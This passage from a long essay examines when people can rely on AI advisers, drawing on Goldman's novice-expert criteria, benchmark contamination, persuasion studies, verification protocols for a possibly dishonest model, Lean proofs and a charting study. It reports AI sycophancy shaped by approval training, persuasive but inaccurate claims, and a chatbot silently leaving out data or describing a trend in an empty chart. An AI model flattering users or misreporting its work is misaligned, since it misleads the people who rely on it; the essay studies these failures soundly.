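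- The question lies outside the domain in which someone has validated the system. The film questions are an example, since skill at answering questions about a plot is no evidence of skill at remembering the colour of a turtle.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same kind of error. The man might notice that it praises whichever option he mentioned last.
- A comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees. A pharmacist who says no to bupropion would be enough to make the woman wait.
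- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider, such as a fact about her own medical history.

Someone who believes in preemption could accept most of this. The first two conditions give reasons to doubt that the system is an authority on the question. When authorities conflict, the user has no single verdict to adopt. Hexsel's *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior* defends a narrower form of preemption that allows laypeople to disagree with an authority in a limited range of cases. The main dispute is about the user's own reasons, and even there Lange is closer to preemption than his terminology suggests. If none of the four conditions holds, he tells the user to defer, and it is not clear what her own reasons then contribute.

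The calculation with two independent opinions suggests that when none of the conditions holds, her own reasons should affect her confidence and whether she looks for a second opinion, but will seldom be strong enough to reverse the system's answer. To overturn the answer of a system that is right nine times in ten, she would need evidence that favours the opposite answer by more than nine to one. An opinion that is right 60% of the time favours it by only three to two.

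The conditions are also hard for a layperson to apply. A general-purpose chatbot answers questions about medicine, law and film in the same manner, and usually doesn't list the domains in which researchers have tested it. Users may not be able to detect bias from a single conversation. Lange concludes that few current AI systems meet the standards for deference, and that specialised tools such as those for reading medical images come closest. The strongest general systems now score well in medical tests, but good performance on written cases doesn't show that a system is reliable for patients who leave out important information.

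### What the woman knows about herself

Suppose an AI system tells a woman taking sertraline that she can add bupropion, but she has read in the leaflet that bupropion can cause seizures. The system's training included a great deal of text about medicines, so its answer very probably takes this risk into account. The warning is a good reason to ask how the risk applies to her, but a poor reason to conclude that the answer is wrong. The same is true if a friend felt dreadful on the combination, because one person's experience adds little to the records of thousands of patients.

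The system's good record is less reassuring if she had a seizure when she was nineteen and forgot to mention it. The system answered a question about a woman with no known history of seizures, and it earned its record on questions like that one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it tells 1,000 women that the combination is suitable for them, and 20 of them left out a past seizure. If the answer is wrong for 15 of those 20 and for ten of the other 980, it is right for 97.5% of the women overall but for only 25% of those who left out a seizure.

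The system is right for 975 of the 1,000 women, or 97.5%. For a woman who knows that she is one of the 20, it is right only 25% of the time. If all 20 rejected the answer, 15 would avoid a mistake and five would turn down a suitable medicine, so the number of correct decisions would rise to 985. A woman can therefore have good reason to reject the answer without knowing more about medicine than the system does, if she knows something about herself that makes this answer much less reliable than usual.

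She may still not realise that the seizure matters. If the system hasn't asked about her history, she can ask which facts about a patient would change the answer and compare the reply with what she knows about herself. She can do this even if she can't judge the answer.

Once she remembers the seizure, she should tell the system and ask again, which Lange also suggests as a way of bringing the user's reasons back in. If it now tells her not to take bupropion, she has learned that the omission mattered. If it explains that a single seizure with a known and temporary cause may not rule the medicine out, it has taken the seizure into account, and she has less reason to override it. Because the risk is so serious, she should still take both answers to a pharmacist before she starts the medicine.

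But a sycophantic system may change its answer just because she sounds worried. She can reduce this risk by starting a new conversation and giving her full history, without mentioning the earlier answer or her doubts about it. If the advice then changes, the seizure is more likely to be the reason than her tone.

The man with the job offer has far more private information, and much of it is about what he values. Once he has told a good system about his income and his partner's, he can defer to it on the tax rules of the country he might move to. But a good track record on tax or visa questions does not make it an authority on how much he would miss his parents. If it recommends going and he feels dismayed, he should give that reaction some weight before he signs, because it is evidence the system did not have.

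## Judging the adviser by signs a layperson can read

A user who defers to a system needs some reason to think it reliable, and if she knows little about the subject, she can't get one by checking its answers against her own knowledge. Goldman studied a version of this problem in which a novice hears two apparent experts contradict each other and has to decide which to believe. The woman taking sertraline would be in this position if an AI system told her she could add bupropion and a health website told her not to. She has no opinion of her own to settle the matter with, and no time to become an expert.

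Goldman listed five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use to judge two experts: how well each one argues, how many other experts agree with each, how people qualified to judge experts rate them, whether either has an interest or bias, and how often each has been right before. Similarly, jurors who did not see a crime can find out whether an eyewitness was there and how good her eyesight is.

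### Winning the argument

Much of what an expert says is esoteric, in Goldman's term, meaning that a novice can't tell whether it is true, so she can't reach the right conclusion just by following the argument. But she may learn something from how two experts debate. If one answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered, a plausible explanation is that the first knows more and is therefore more likely to be right. Goldman thought quick, smooth replies were a much weaker sign, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can produce them too.

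An AI system can easily produce all of this, and it can answer any objection within seconds, whichever side the user asks it to defend. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured how persuasive such systems are. People in Britain rated their agreement with a policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI system, typically for 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about something unrelated did, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points further (95% interval 3.1 to 6.1).

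Most of the AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much they wrote. They averaged 294 words per reply and responded almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. In a second study, Hackenburg and colleagues held some of the systems to human length and speed, which then did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI (a difference of 0.0 points, from −1.7 to 1.6). The restricted systems also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Because the restriction changed length, speed and the number of claims together, it can't show which mattered most. But across the 13 groups of human and AI persuaders in the two studies, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of *accurate* claims explained only 75%.

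The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether listeners thought the persuader had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). Much of the persuasion had worn off when the researchers surveyed people again five to ten months later. The AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4. But this does little to protect users who act on advice soon after getting it.

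The study shows that a user learns very little from the fact that an AI system argued well, since it could probably have argued about as well for the opposite conclusion. It doesn't show that AI advisers generally mislead people. The researchers instructed these systems to persuade, which is not what most people want from an adviser, and changing one's mind about a policy isn't necessarily a mistake.

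### Agreement that adds nothing

A novice might also count the experts on each side. This is often sensible, but Goldman showed that the value of the count depends on how those experts reached their views. If a guru's followers believe whatever he says, a thousand of them provide no more evidence than the guru alone.

He made the point with probabilities. Let *H* be the claim, *X* the event that one adviser asserts it, and *Y* the event that another adviser asserts it too. The strength of their combined evidence is

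[P(X | H) ÷ P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) ÷ P(Y | X and not H)]

The left-hand bracket compares how likely the original adviser is to assert the claim when it is true and when it is false. The right-hand bracket does the same for the other adviser's agreement, given what the original adviser has already said. If the other adviser is just as likely to agree whether the claim is true or false, that bracket equals 1 and the agreement adds no evidence for the claim.

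Suppose the woman thinks bupropion is as likely to be suitable for her as not. A system that is right 80% of the time says it is suitable, which raises her confidence to 80%. Someone else then agrees.

| Who agrees | Chance of agreeing if the system is right | Chance of agreeing if it is wrong | Her confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who worked it out separately and is also right 80% of the time | 80% | 20% | 94% |
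| Someone who looked for mistakes in the system's answer but misses most of them | 90% | 60% | 86% |
| Someone who repeats most of what the system says | 70% | 70% | 80% |

The person in the last row sometimes disagrees with the system but still adds nothing, because the disagreements are unrelated to the system's mistakes. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector".

Agreement of this kind is easy to get from AI. The woman's cousin may have asked the same chatbot, and a reassuring web page may have been written with it. Another company's model may have learned from much the same text and so make the same mistakes. A pharmacist's agreement is worth more if he works from her records without seeing the system's answer, or if he reads the answer and looks for risks it left out. If he only glances at the answer and approves it, his agreement belongs near the last row of the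 table. The woman can therefore learn more by asking people how they reached their views than by collecting more opinions.

### Scores and certificates

A patient who knows no medicine can rely on a medical school or licensing board that has examined her doctor. Goldman regarded credentials as a form of agreement among experts, because examiners pass candidates who have mastered the methods and facts the examiners consider fundamental. The patient has to trust the examiners instead of assessing the doctor's knowledge herself.

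Much of the evidence a layperson can use to judge an AI system comes from benchmarks, the standard sets of questions that developers use to compare models. High scores are evidence of ability, but passing a licensing exam is better evidence about a doctor than about a model. The doctor has also examined patients under supervision, and people who know the answers usually have other skills too, such as noticing that a patient has left something out. A language model can know the answers but lack those skills, as the trial by Bean and colleagues suggested.

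A benchmark can also overstate how well a model answers new questions. Once a test is public, its questions and answers may end up in the text developers use to train models. Suppose a model has already seen 200 of a test's 500 questions. If it gets 98% of those right and 70% of the others, it will score 81%, but a user with a new question can expect it to be right only 70% of the time. Keeping the questions secret can reduce the problem, but a user generally can't tell how well they have been kept secret.

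Developers also choose which scores to publish and how to run the tests. During a test, a model may have more time to reason than the version on the user's phone, or access to tools which that version lacks. A developer may also have written the test, as OpenAI did with its medical benchmark.

A certificate from an independent body could avoid some of these problems if it stated which version of the system the body had tested and for what use. It would then be good evidence about that use, though not about others.

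### Interests and approval

If two people contradict each other and only one has a reason to lie, it makes sense to believe the other. Goldman thought an expert's interests were often among the easiest things for a novice to discover. He cited a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations but only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Bias may not explain the whole gap, because companies may sponsor research on their more promising drugs. But a reader who knows nothing else about two conflicting reports has some reason to prefer the independent one.

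AI developers have reasons to want accurate advice, since harmful answers can bring bad publicity and lawsuits. But they also have an interest in keeping their users, and many train their models partly on human approval, which can make the models sycophantic. This bias is harder to correct for than a drug company's. Readers know that the company wants its drug to look good and can discount its claims accordingly, but a sycophantic system's bias changes direction from one user to the next.

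The man with the job offer can test for this without knowing how the system works. He could describe his situation in two separate conversations, giving the same facts but sounding eager to go in one and reluctant in the other. If the recommendation changes with his tone, he should give it no weight. If it stays the same, he has ruled out one kind of bias, but the system might still favour careers over families no matter who asks.

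Goldman was more worried about biases that affect a whole field, because a novice can't discover them by consulting another expert in it. Training AI systems on human approval could cause such a bias. If several developers use similar methods, their systems may all flatter a user in the same way, and the user may mistake this for independent agreement.

### Track records

Goldman thought that past success might be the novice's best evidence. But someone who can't judge an expert's current answer presumably couldn't have judged the earlier ones either. Goldman replied that a claim can be esoteric at one time and easy to check later. Only someone with special knowledge can predict in 2000 that an eclipse will be visible in Santa Fe on a particular day in 2130, but anyone in Santa Fe that day will be able to see whether it happens. Similarly, a driver who couldn't have diagnosed the fault in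 her car can tell that it starts again after the repair.

Repeated success is unlikely to be luck when there are many possible answers, as when a doctor has to pick one medicine from thousands. If a few experts have visibly succeeded, a novice also has some reason to trust the people those experts train or vouch for.

An AI system's record is harder to use. A user can mostly check answers about things she understands, such as recipes or spreadsheet formulas, and success with these is weak evidence that the system is right about drug interactions. The record may also belong to an earlier model, because developers often update a system without changing its name. A new version usually resembles the old one but can be worse in some respects, as OpenAI's withdrawn update to GPT-4o was. A single user would also need decades to distinguish a good adviser from a slightly better one, as the earlier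 calculation about trials showed.

She could rely on other people's experience instead, but even perfect public records can mislead a community. In *Track Records*, Huang simulated scientists estimating how often a coin lands heads. In each round, every scientist tossed the coin once and combined the result, to varying degrees, with the opinions of those who had predicted best so far. They could all see everyone's full record. On average over 600 runs, they ended up less accurate than scientists who ignored each other, and the scientists consulted most were less reliably the most accurate.

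The trouble began when a few scientists predicted the first tosses well by chance. The others moved towards their opinions, and soon everyone's predictions were too similar to tell from the records who was best. Accuracy improved greatly when the scientists waited until the 51st round before consulting each other.

Huang modelled a community of researchers who learn from one another, so the result applies only loosely to someone choosing a chatbot. It is still a reason to be wary of a new model's reputation in its first weeks, when a few impressive answers can circulate widely and many of the people who recommend the model may be repeating what they have heard.

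### Whether these signs help anyone trust better

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, agrees that Goldman's five kinds of evidence are genuine signs of a reliable expert and that people already use them. But he argues that they don't help people who are unsure whom to trust, or who trust the wrong side, because using them well in a real dispute takes expertise that novices lack.

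Levy's main example is climate change. Those who deny that humans are causing it include fluent speakers and some experts with excellent credentials. They say that climate scientists agree because of groupthink, that research grants give these scientists a financial interest, and that someone has manipulated the temperature record. These accusations are false, but a novice can't easily show it. For instance, scientists have to rely on each other's work to some extent, and only someone who knows the field can tell when they rely on it too much. Levy compares the novice who tries to judge such matters to an expert who speaks confidently outside her own field, which philosophers call epistemic trespassing. If the expert is unreliable there, the novice will be at least as unreliable.

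On his view, the signs only extend trust that a person already has. Someone who trusts universities will trust the people they give degrees to, and someone who trusts other institutions will trust the people those institutions endorse. Likewise, a user who trusts OpenAI may be impressed that doctors rated its system's answers safe, while her neighbour dismisses the ratings as marketing. Neither can tell from the published figure whether the doctors saw a fair sample or looked for the right mistakes.

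The best reply on Goldman's side is that some trust starts with a result anyone can see. Levy concedes that a novice can sometimes choose between two mechanics by their record of repairs, and can notice when ChatGPT produces nonsense. Once she has seen such a result, she can extend her trust to those who trained the mechanic or whose work he depends on. "Only" extending trust is then no great defect, because the trust began with something she could check.

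Levy's examples are also unusually hard. He notes himself that disputes tend not to last when a track record is clear, so those that remain are mostly ones in which the signs have failed. Their failure there doesn't show that they fail in less contested cases, such as choosing a system to plan a conference. Goldman didn't claim that the signs always work, and he thought a novice's situation was often daunting.

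But the reply depends on a visible result, and visible results can show less than they seem to. As Levy says, new brake pads that work are evidence that the mechanic can fit brake pads, not that the car needed them. Similarly, a user can tell from a chatbot's sensible prose that it hasn't broken down, but a wrong answer about bupropion would be sensible prose too.

Levy proposes improving the signs instead of asking people to read them more skilfully. When towns grew too large for buyers to know their sellers, trade associations and governments developed other ways to guarantee quality. If independent testers did this for AI systems, and unreliable systems couldn't get a good rating, a user could choose well without understanding the tests, though she would still have to trust the testers.

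### Where only experts can recognise experts

Only some subjects produce visible results. Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, calls a domain obvious if it produces results that an ordinary adult can judge. Someone who knows nothing about aeronautics can still see that planes rarely crash. In a subtle domain, only an expert can tell good work from bad. To most people, a sound proof in number theory looks no different from gibberish.

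A subtle domain may be connected to an obvious one. Few people can assess particle physics, but nuclear engineers depend on it, and anyone can see whether a reactor works. Nguyen calls a subtle domain with no such connection a cognitive island. On an island, only experts can recognise an expert. He thinks morality and the appreciation of art are the most likely examples.

Everyone can soon see whether a conference schedule was right or wrong, as they can with a weather forecast. An organiser who has used an AI system to schedule several conferences therefore has a track record to judge it by, at least for schedules of similar difficulty.

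The woman's own case is like a single bridge that has stood for a month, which gives an outsider little evidence about whether it will survive a flood. Pharmacology as a whole is easier to judge, because researchers compare thousands of patients and count seizures and deaths, and a layperson can recognise a death. She therefore has good reason to trust the field and its licensed pharmacists. She can extend that trust to an AI system if pharmacists or trials have tested it on questions like hers, but not just because it writes like a pharmacist.

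If the advice about visas is wrong, the man with the job offer will soon find out from the immigration office, but he has little or no independent way to check advice about how much weight to give his parents.

Some philosophers have concluded that advice is useless in subjects where only experts can recognise experts, because the people who can identify a good adviser don't need one. Nguyen disagrees, since most people are somewhere between novice and expert. For example, a man knows a good deal about his own life. If a friend keeps raising considerations he had missed, and he sees each time that they matter, he has reason to think her judgement is better than his.

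But he has to use his own judgement to recognise hers, and if his is badly mistaken, he will choose advisers who share the mistake. Suppose he undervalues his family. An adviser that puts ambition first will seem wise to him, and after some weeks of its advice he will undervalue his family more. His friend will then start to sound timid, and the next adviser he chooses will be more extreme than the last. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber. It can happen without anyone being lazy or dishonest, and the man will see no obvious failure, like a collapsed bridge, that shows he has gone wrong.

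AI systems could make this trap easier to fall into. Nguyen thinks people can recognise a better judge partly by her ability to explain their own half-formed intuitions better than they can. When a friend does this, it is some evidence of insight, partly because she couldn't do it for every view. A language model can put almost any intuition into good words, including a mistaken one, and training on approval may encourage it to do so.

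Nguyen found no easy solution. Trusting everyone equally would remove the man's bias from the choice, but Nguyen cites simulations in which this worked only if confident people also tended to be right. A more modest step would be for the man to consult some people he did not choose for their views, such as his parents and colleagues, though his parents have an interest in the answer.

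## Checking the advice piece by piece

A user who can't tell whether an adviser is reliable may still be able to check the advice itself. For many problems, an answer is easier to check than to find, so she can check it without knowing as much as the adviser.

### A maze and a timetable

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, describe someone who asks an AI system whether a maze has a path from entrance to exit. If the system only answers yes, she has to solve the maze herself, take its word for it or ignore it. If it also draws the path, she can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. She then has to look only at the squares on the path, whereas solving the maze might mean exploring every dead end.

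The difference is much larger in graph colouring. A graph is a set of dots with lines joining some of them, and the task is to colour each dot red, green or blue so that no line joins two dots of the same colour. In an exam timetable, for example, the dots can be exams, with a line joining any two that share a student, and the colours can be three available sessions. There are about 206 trillion ways (3³⁰) to assign thirty exams to three sessions. Clever methods avoid trying them all, but every known method can take impractically long on some large graphs. If 60 pairs of exams share a student, checking a finished timetable takes 60 comparisons.

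The drawn path and the finished timetable are certificates. A certificate is material that comes with an answer and makes checking the answer easier than finding it. Fok and Weld think that an AI system's explanations improve people's decisions only to the extent that they serve as certificates. The user also needs to check the certificate against something the system doesn't control. If the system had redrawn the maze along with the path, she could follow the path without crossing a wall and still not know whether it solved the original maze.

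A valid path through a maze proves that one exists. If the system draws a path that runs through a wall, there may still be a valid one that it missed. To show that no path exists, the system could shade every square that can be reached from the entrance. If walls enclose the shaded area and the exit lies outside it, there is no path. In graph colouring, four dots that are all joined to one another prove that three colours are too few. But some graphs without such a group can't be coloured with three colours either, and nobody has found a short form of proof that works for all of them.

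Advice has the same asymmetry between claims that something exists and claims that nothing does. "There is a direct train at 9:40" is easy to confirm from a timetable. "Nothing in your medical history rules out this medicine" is harder to confirm, because one past seizure might refute it but no single fact can establish it. The claim that a conference schedule has no clashes is similar, but the organiser can list every place where a clash could occur and check each one.

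### Questioning the system about its own answer

Zhang and colleagues worked out when questioning an AI system is enough for a person to safely accept such a claim from it. They started from interactive proofs, which computer scientists introduced in the 1980s. In these, a powerful and possibly dishonest prover tries to convince a weaker verifier, who chooses the questions. In their version, the prover is a language model, and the verifier is a person with limited time who sometimes makes mistakes.

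The conference organiser would first write down every requirement the schedule must meet. After that, neither the schedule nor the list changes. She picks a requirement at random, such as that Lee's two sessions don't overlap, and asks the system to show her the entries that settle it. She compares these with the original records, in case the system has misquoted a time. She rejects the schedule if the check fails; otherwise she counts the result as evidence and picks another requirement. She accepts the schedule once she has enough evidence, and rejects it if she runs out of time first, even though she hasn't found anything wrong with it.

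She can also ask why the system put the keynote in the morning, and the reply may help her decide where to look next. But the reply isn't evidence that the schedule is sound, because the system could give an equally good reply for a schedule with a clash. A check provides evidence only if a faulty schedule has a known chance of failing it, whatever the system says.

Suppose a false claim would pass a particular check with probability at most *q*. The organiser starts with an evidence value of 1 and multiplies it by 1/*q* for each pass. If she is willing to accept a false claim 5% of the time, she accepts the claim once the value reaches 1/0.05, or 20. When *q* is one half, each pass doubles the value, so she accepts after five passes, when the value is 32. If she carries out only 90% of her checks correctly, and the rest might pass anything, a false claim could pass up to 55% of the time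 (1 − 0.9 × 0.5). Five passes then give a value just under 20, so she needs a sixth.

Zhang and colleagues proved two guarantees about this procedure. If the claim is false, the chance that she ever accepts it is at most the level she chose, here 5%, even if the system is dishonest, far cleverer than she is, and adapts its replies to her questions. But she must have a correct upper limit on how often each check would pass a false claim, and a correct lower limit on how often she carries out a check properly. Both limits must hold regardless of how the conversation has gone so far.

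If the claim is true and the system is honest, then

P(she accepts) ≥ (*a*₁ × *c*₁) × (*a*₂ × *c*₂) × … × (*a*ₖ × *c*ₖ)

Here *a* is the lowest chance that the system supplies a usable answer in a given round, *c* is the lowest chance that she checks it correctly, and *k* is the number of rounds she needs. She must also have time for *k* rounds. Neither guarantee requires the rounds to be independent.

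Each additional check makes a false claim less likely to pass, but it also gives a true claim another chance to fail, because the system may cite the wrong record or the user may misread the right one.

They also cover only one review of one fixed claim. If the organiser finds a clash, she will naturally ask the system to fix it, and the corrected schedule needs a new review. Suppose she reviews twenty versions that all contain a clash, with a 5% chance of missing the clash each time. The chance that she accepts at least one is 64%.

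### How many checks are enough

Suppose a schedule must meet 50 requirements but breaks one, and the organiser checks them at random without repeating any. After 47 checks, three are left, so the chance that she has missed the broken one is 6%. After 48 it is 4%. She needs 48 checks to get the chance down to 5% or less, so she might as well check all 50.

She needs more passes, 149, if she samples with repetition, drawing from the full list each time as in the version Zhang and colleagues describe. For a list of 100 requirements and an organiser who checks correctly 90% of the time, they calculate that she would need 332. If she makes only a fifth of her checks at random and spends the rest on entries that look suspicious, the figure rises to 1,663. In practice her suspicions would probably lead her to a clash much sooner, but the guarantee doesn't count them because nobody knows how reliable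 they are.

Random checks are more useful when mistakes are common. If a tenth of the steps in a long argument are faulty, 29 independent random checks have about a 95% chance of including at least one faulty step (1 − 0.9²⁹). But people also reject some sound steps. If the user wrongly rejects 2% of them, a completely sound argument will pass all 29 checks only about 56% of the time (0.98²⁹).

Even if she rarely accepts a faulty argument, many of the arguments she accepts can be faulty if few of those she checks are sound. Suppose she applies the 29-check test to 100 arguments, ten of them sound. She will accept about six of the ten. A faulty argument passes only if every check lands on a sound step and she wrongly rejects none of those steps, which happens about 2.6% of the time ((0.9 × 0.98)²⁹). She will therefore accept two or three of the 90 faulty arguments, so roughly three in ten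 of those she accepts will be faulty. She would do much better with a system whose arguments were usually sound, so the system's general reliability still matters when she checks each answer.

The calculation also assumes that a faulty argument has many faulty steps, but one is enough to ruin a proof or a diagnosis. If one step in a 100-step argument is wrong, a user who checks 29 steps at random will miss the error 71% of the time.

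### Making one mistake easy to find

Some problems allow a check that is likely to expose even a single mistake. The standard example is a method Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977 for checking the multiplication of matrices, which are grids of numbers. If a system claims that the product of two large matrices *A* and *B* is *C*, the method tests that claim without redoing the laborious multiplication.

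Let *A* have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* the rows (2, 0) and (1, 5). Their product has the rows (4, 10) and (10, 20), but the system's answer, *C*, has 21 as its last number. To check *C*, the user tosses a coin for each of its columns and writes 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Suppose she gets (1, 1). She multiplies *B* by this column, which gives (2, 6), and then *A* by the result, which gives (14, 30). If *C* were correct, multiplying it by (1, 1) would also give (14, 30), but it gives (14, 31), so she has caught the mistake. If she had tossed (1, 0), both calculations would have given (4, 10) and she would have missed it.

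If a column contains a mistake, at most one result of that column's coin toss can hide it, whatever the other coins show. A wrong product therefore passes each check at most half the time, even if only one number in a million is wrong. The chance that it passes five checks is at most 1 in 32, or about 3%. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, the ordinary method of multiplying them takes a billion multiplications, while five of these checks take 15 million.

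The organiser has no comparable shortcut when checking the schedule one requirement at a time, because each check covers only that requirement, whereas each of Freivalds's checks involves the whole product.

Small checks may not always suit people better than one large one. Zhang and colleagues compare five of Freivalds's checks on 20-by-20 matrices with multiplying the matrices directly. They aim for at most a 5% chance of accepting a wrong product and at least a 90% chance of accepting a right one. The small checks meet both targets, at 3.3% and 91.1%. Direct multiplication misses the first, at 6.2%, because they assume a person is more likely to slip when doing it. But when they halve the mental effort they assume direct multiplication takes, it meets both targets and accepts right products more often than the small checks do. They also cite earlier experiments in which each judge saw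 only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments but often disagreed about individual steps, and their combined verdicts were unreliable.

Nobody has yet measured how reliably people carry out checks of this kind. In the simulations by Zhang and colleagues, a second language model took the person's place and chose its own questions instead of following the prescribed checks and threshold. In one pairing, Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6. On 198 difficult science questions, Haiku accepted 67% of Sonnet's correct initial answers without change and 15% of its wrong ones. On 513 questions from a harder test, it accepted 25% of the correct answers and 32% of the wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Haiku may have lacked the knowledge to challenge the harder answers, a problem a layperson would share.

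### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, a computer can do the checking. A proof assistant, such as the widely used Lean, is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language, where every definition and step is explicit. If Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the definitions and basic assumptions, barring a fault in Lean itself. The reader doesn't have to sample the steps, because Lean has checked them all.

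But the formal statement may differ from the one the mathematician had in mind. Suppose she wants to show that every number with a certain property is even, and the translation into Lean accidentally describes a property that no number has. The formal statement is then true, since there are no exceptions to it, and Lean will accept a proof, but she will have learned nothing about the numbers she was interested in. A formula may also mean something slightly different from what a reader expects, because Lean treats any number divided by zero as zero.

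Someone who understands the subject therefore has to read the formal statement and its definitions, but not the proof. This usually saves a lot of reading, since a theorem that takes a few lines to state can take hundreds of pages to prove.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased model had largely produced, arranged in 372 families of related results. They came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. At the end of November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof.

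The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing proofs and clarifying assumptions. Readers can easily miss a sign error. A proof assistant would reject a step that depends on one, but it can only check arguments that someone has translated into a formal language.

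Seventeen of 722 manuscripts is a small share, but few people had read any of them by then. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. According to Infobae, he worries most about the manuscripts without a Lean proof, which are the majority. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his own field, of which seven seemed relevant to him and only one had formal verification (Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026)). Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thought OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first.

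Even experts can't always check the rest by reading. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found one of his favourite problems among the model's claimed solutions but thought the paper was unintelligible. A Lean proof would have shown him that the formal statement was true, but he might still not have understood why. It also wouldn't have shown whether the result was new or important, as Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* points out.

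AI systems can also write the formal proofs. OpenAI says its model took about 88 hours to develop its proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion, and that formalising and verifying it took another 17 (Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*). For ten results OpenAI released in August, people wrote the manuscripts with the model's help and the model then formalised them, according to a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. The steps can still be trusted, because Lean checks them no matter who wrote them. But if the model also writes the formal statement, a person still has to confirm that it expresses the intended claim.

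The organiser could run into this problem on a smaller scale. Suppose she asks the system that made the schedule to write a program that checks it, and the program reports no clashes. It may have checked the rooms but not the speakers. She can test this even if she can't read code, by putting Lee in two rooms at once and seeing whether the program reports a clash. If it does, it can catch that kind of clash, and she should then try the other kinds on her list.

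### When nobody has a complete list

The organiser can check the schedule because she can list everything that could be wrong with it. The woman who wants to add bupropion to her sertraline can't make such a list for the answer she gets, and looking up each claim in it won't show her that it leaves out the risk of seizures.

To find what the answer left out, she needs a list from another source. The leaflet in the bupropion packet names the conditions in which people shouldn't take it, and she can check whether each one applies to her. This is better than guessing which parts of her history matter. But the leaflet doesn't take account of her doses, and she may not recognise every condition from its description. A pharmacist would have a fuller list and could put the questions in words she understands.

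Medical advice can also go wrong in ways that checking each part separately won't reveal, because two medicines may each be suitable alone but dangerous together. Zhang and colleagues deal with this problem in the conference schedule by including every pair of sessions in the list of requirements. Ten sessions make 45 pairs, and checking each pair for shared speakers and shared rooms accounts for 90 of the 100 requirements. Twenty sessions would bring the total to 400. A patient who takes eight medicines has 28 pairs to check, and if three medicines can interact in a way that no two of them do, she has another 56 combinations. Researchers have studied many of the pairs but far fewer of the larger combinations, so for some of them she would have no record to check against.

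The man with the job offer has a different problem. Even if everything the system told him about visas and rents is right, he can't conclude that he should go, because a system that recommended staying could have cited the same facts. The recommendation depends on how much each fact matters to him, and nobody has a record of that to check the recommendation against. Zhang and colleagues therefore limit their model to claims that are definitely true or false, which excludes contested judgments and questions of personal preference.

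He could still test how the recommendation depends on its parts. He could ask which facts would have to change for the system to advise him to stay. If it answers that his father's health would have to get worse, he has learned how much weight it gave to his father. He can disagree with that weight without showing that any statement was false.

### Charts that check themselves

Users sometimes check an answer against evidence that the same system has produced. In *Vibe Visualizing*, Lee, Ward and colleagues (2026) studied this with 20 people who had no training or experience in making charts. Each person completed three tasks with ChatGPT, using a dataset about either films or cars. One task was to help an investor see which kinds of film performed better. Participants had no time limit and wrote down what they had learned from the charts.

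Readers can normally use a chart to check what someone says about the data. In the sessions Lee and colleagues studied, ChatGPT drew the charts from its own analysis, so they were not an independent check on whether it had interpreted the data correctly. Across 60 sessions and 178 charts, the researchers found only three attempts to verify the data, mainly by asking ChatGPT about its methods or equations.

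The charts needed more scrutiny. Lee and colleagues judged 22 of them unusable and another 20 hard to learn much from. ChatGPT didn't present any of these 42 as faulty, though it sometimes offered an optional improvement. Participants recorded 11 factually wrong conclusions. They hadn't copied any of these from ChatGPT, and ten came from badly designed or cluttered charts, so a poor chart could mislead them even when its accompanying text didn't. Participants still rated their confidence in the results at 3.7 out of 5 on average, and several gave the clarity of the charts as a reason for their trust.

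The participants were mostly students, and nothing depended on their conclusions, so people with money at stake might have checked more. The study also had no comparison group, so it can't show whether novices would have done better without AI. Newer systems may produce better charts. When Lee and colleagues gave the opening requests to Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the charts had fewer than half as many design flaws on average. But Claude often left out data without saying so, and once described a "strong downward slope" in an empty chart.

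Lee and colleagues recommend showing a second view of the data next to the chart, such as totals that come straight from the source. If the two disagree, the user knows something is wrong. The second view is useful only if it doesn't rely on the same intermediate calculations as the chart, or it will repeat their mistakes. A novice could do something similar by choosing a few points on the chart and recalculating them from the original table.

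This would catch a misplaced point, but not the problem that two participants in the study ran into. They asked about film budgets and revenues over time and got line charts that looked almost the same but showed opposite trends. ChatGPT had plotted yearly averages in one chart and yearly totals in the other. Suppose ten films came out in one year with an average budget of $50 million, and thirty in a later year with an average of $30 million. The total rises from $500 million to $900 million while the average falls, and both charts can be accurate at every point. A novice who checked each point against the right formula would accept either chart. To know what the trend meant, she would have to ask whether it showed totals or averages, and which mattered to the investor.

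## Having a second AI argue or check

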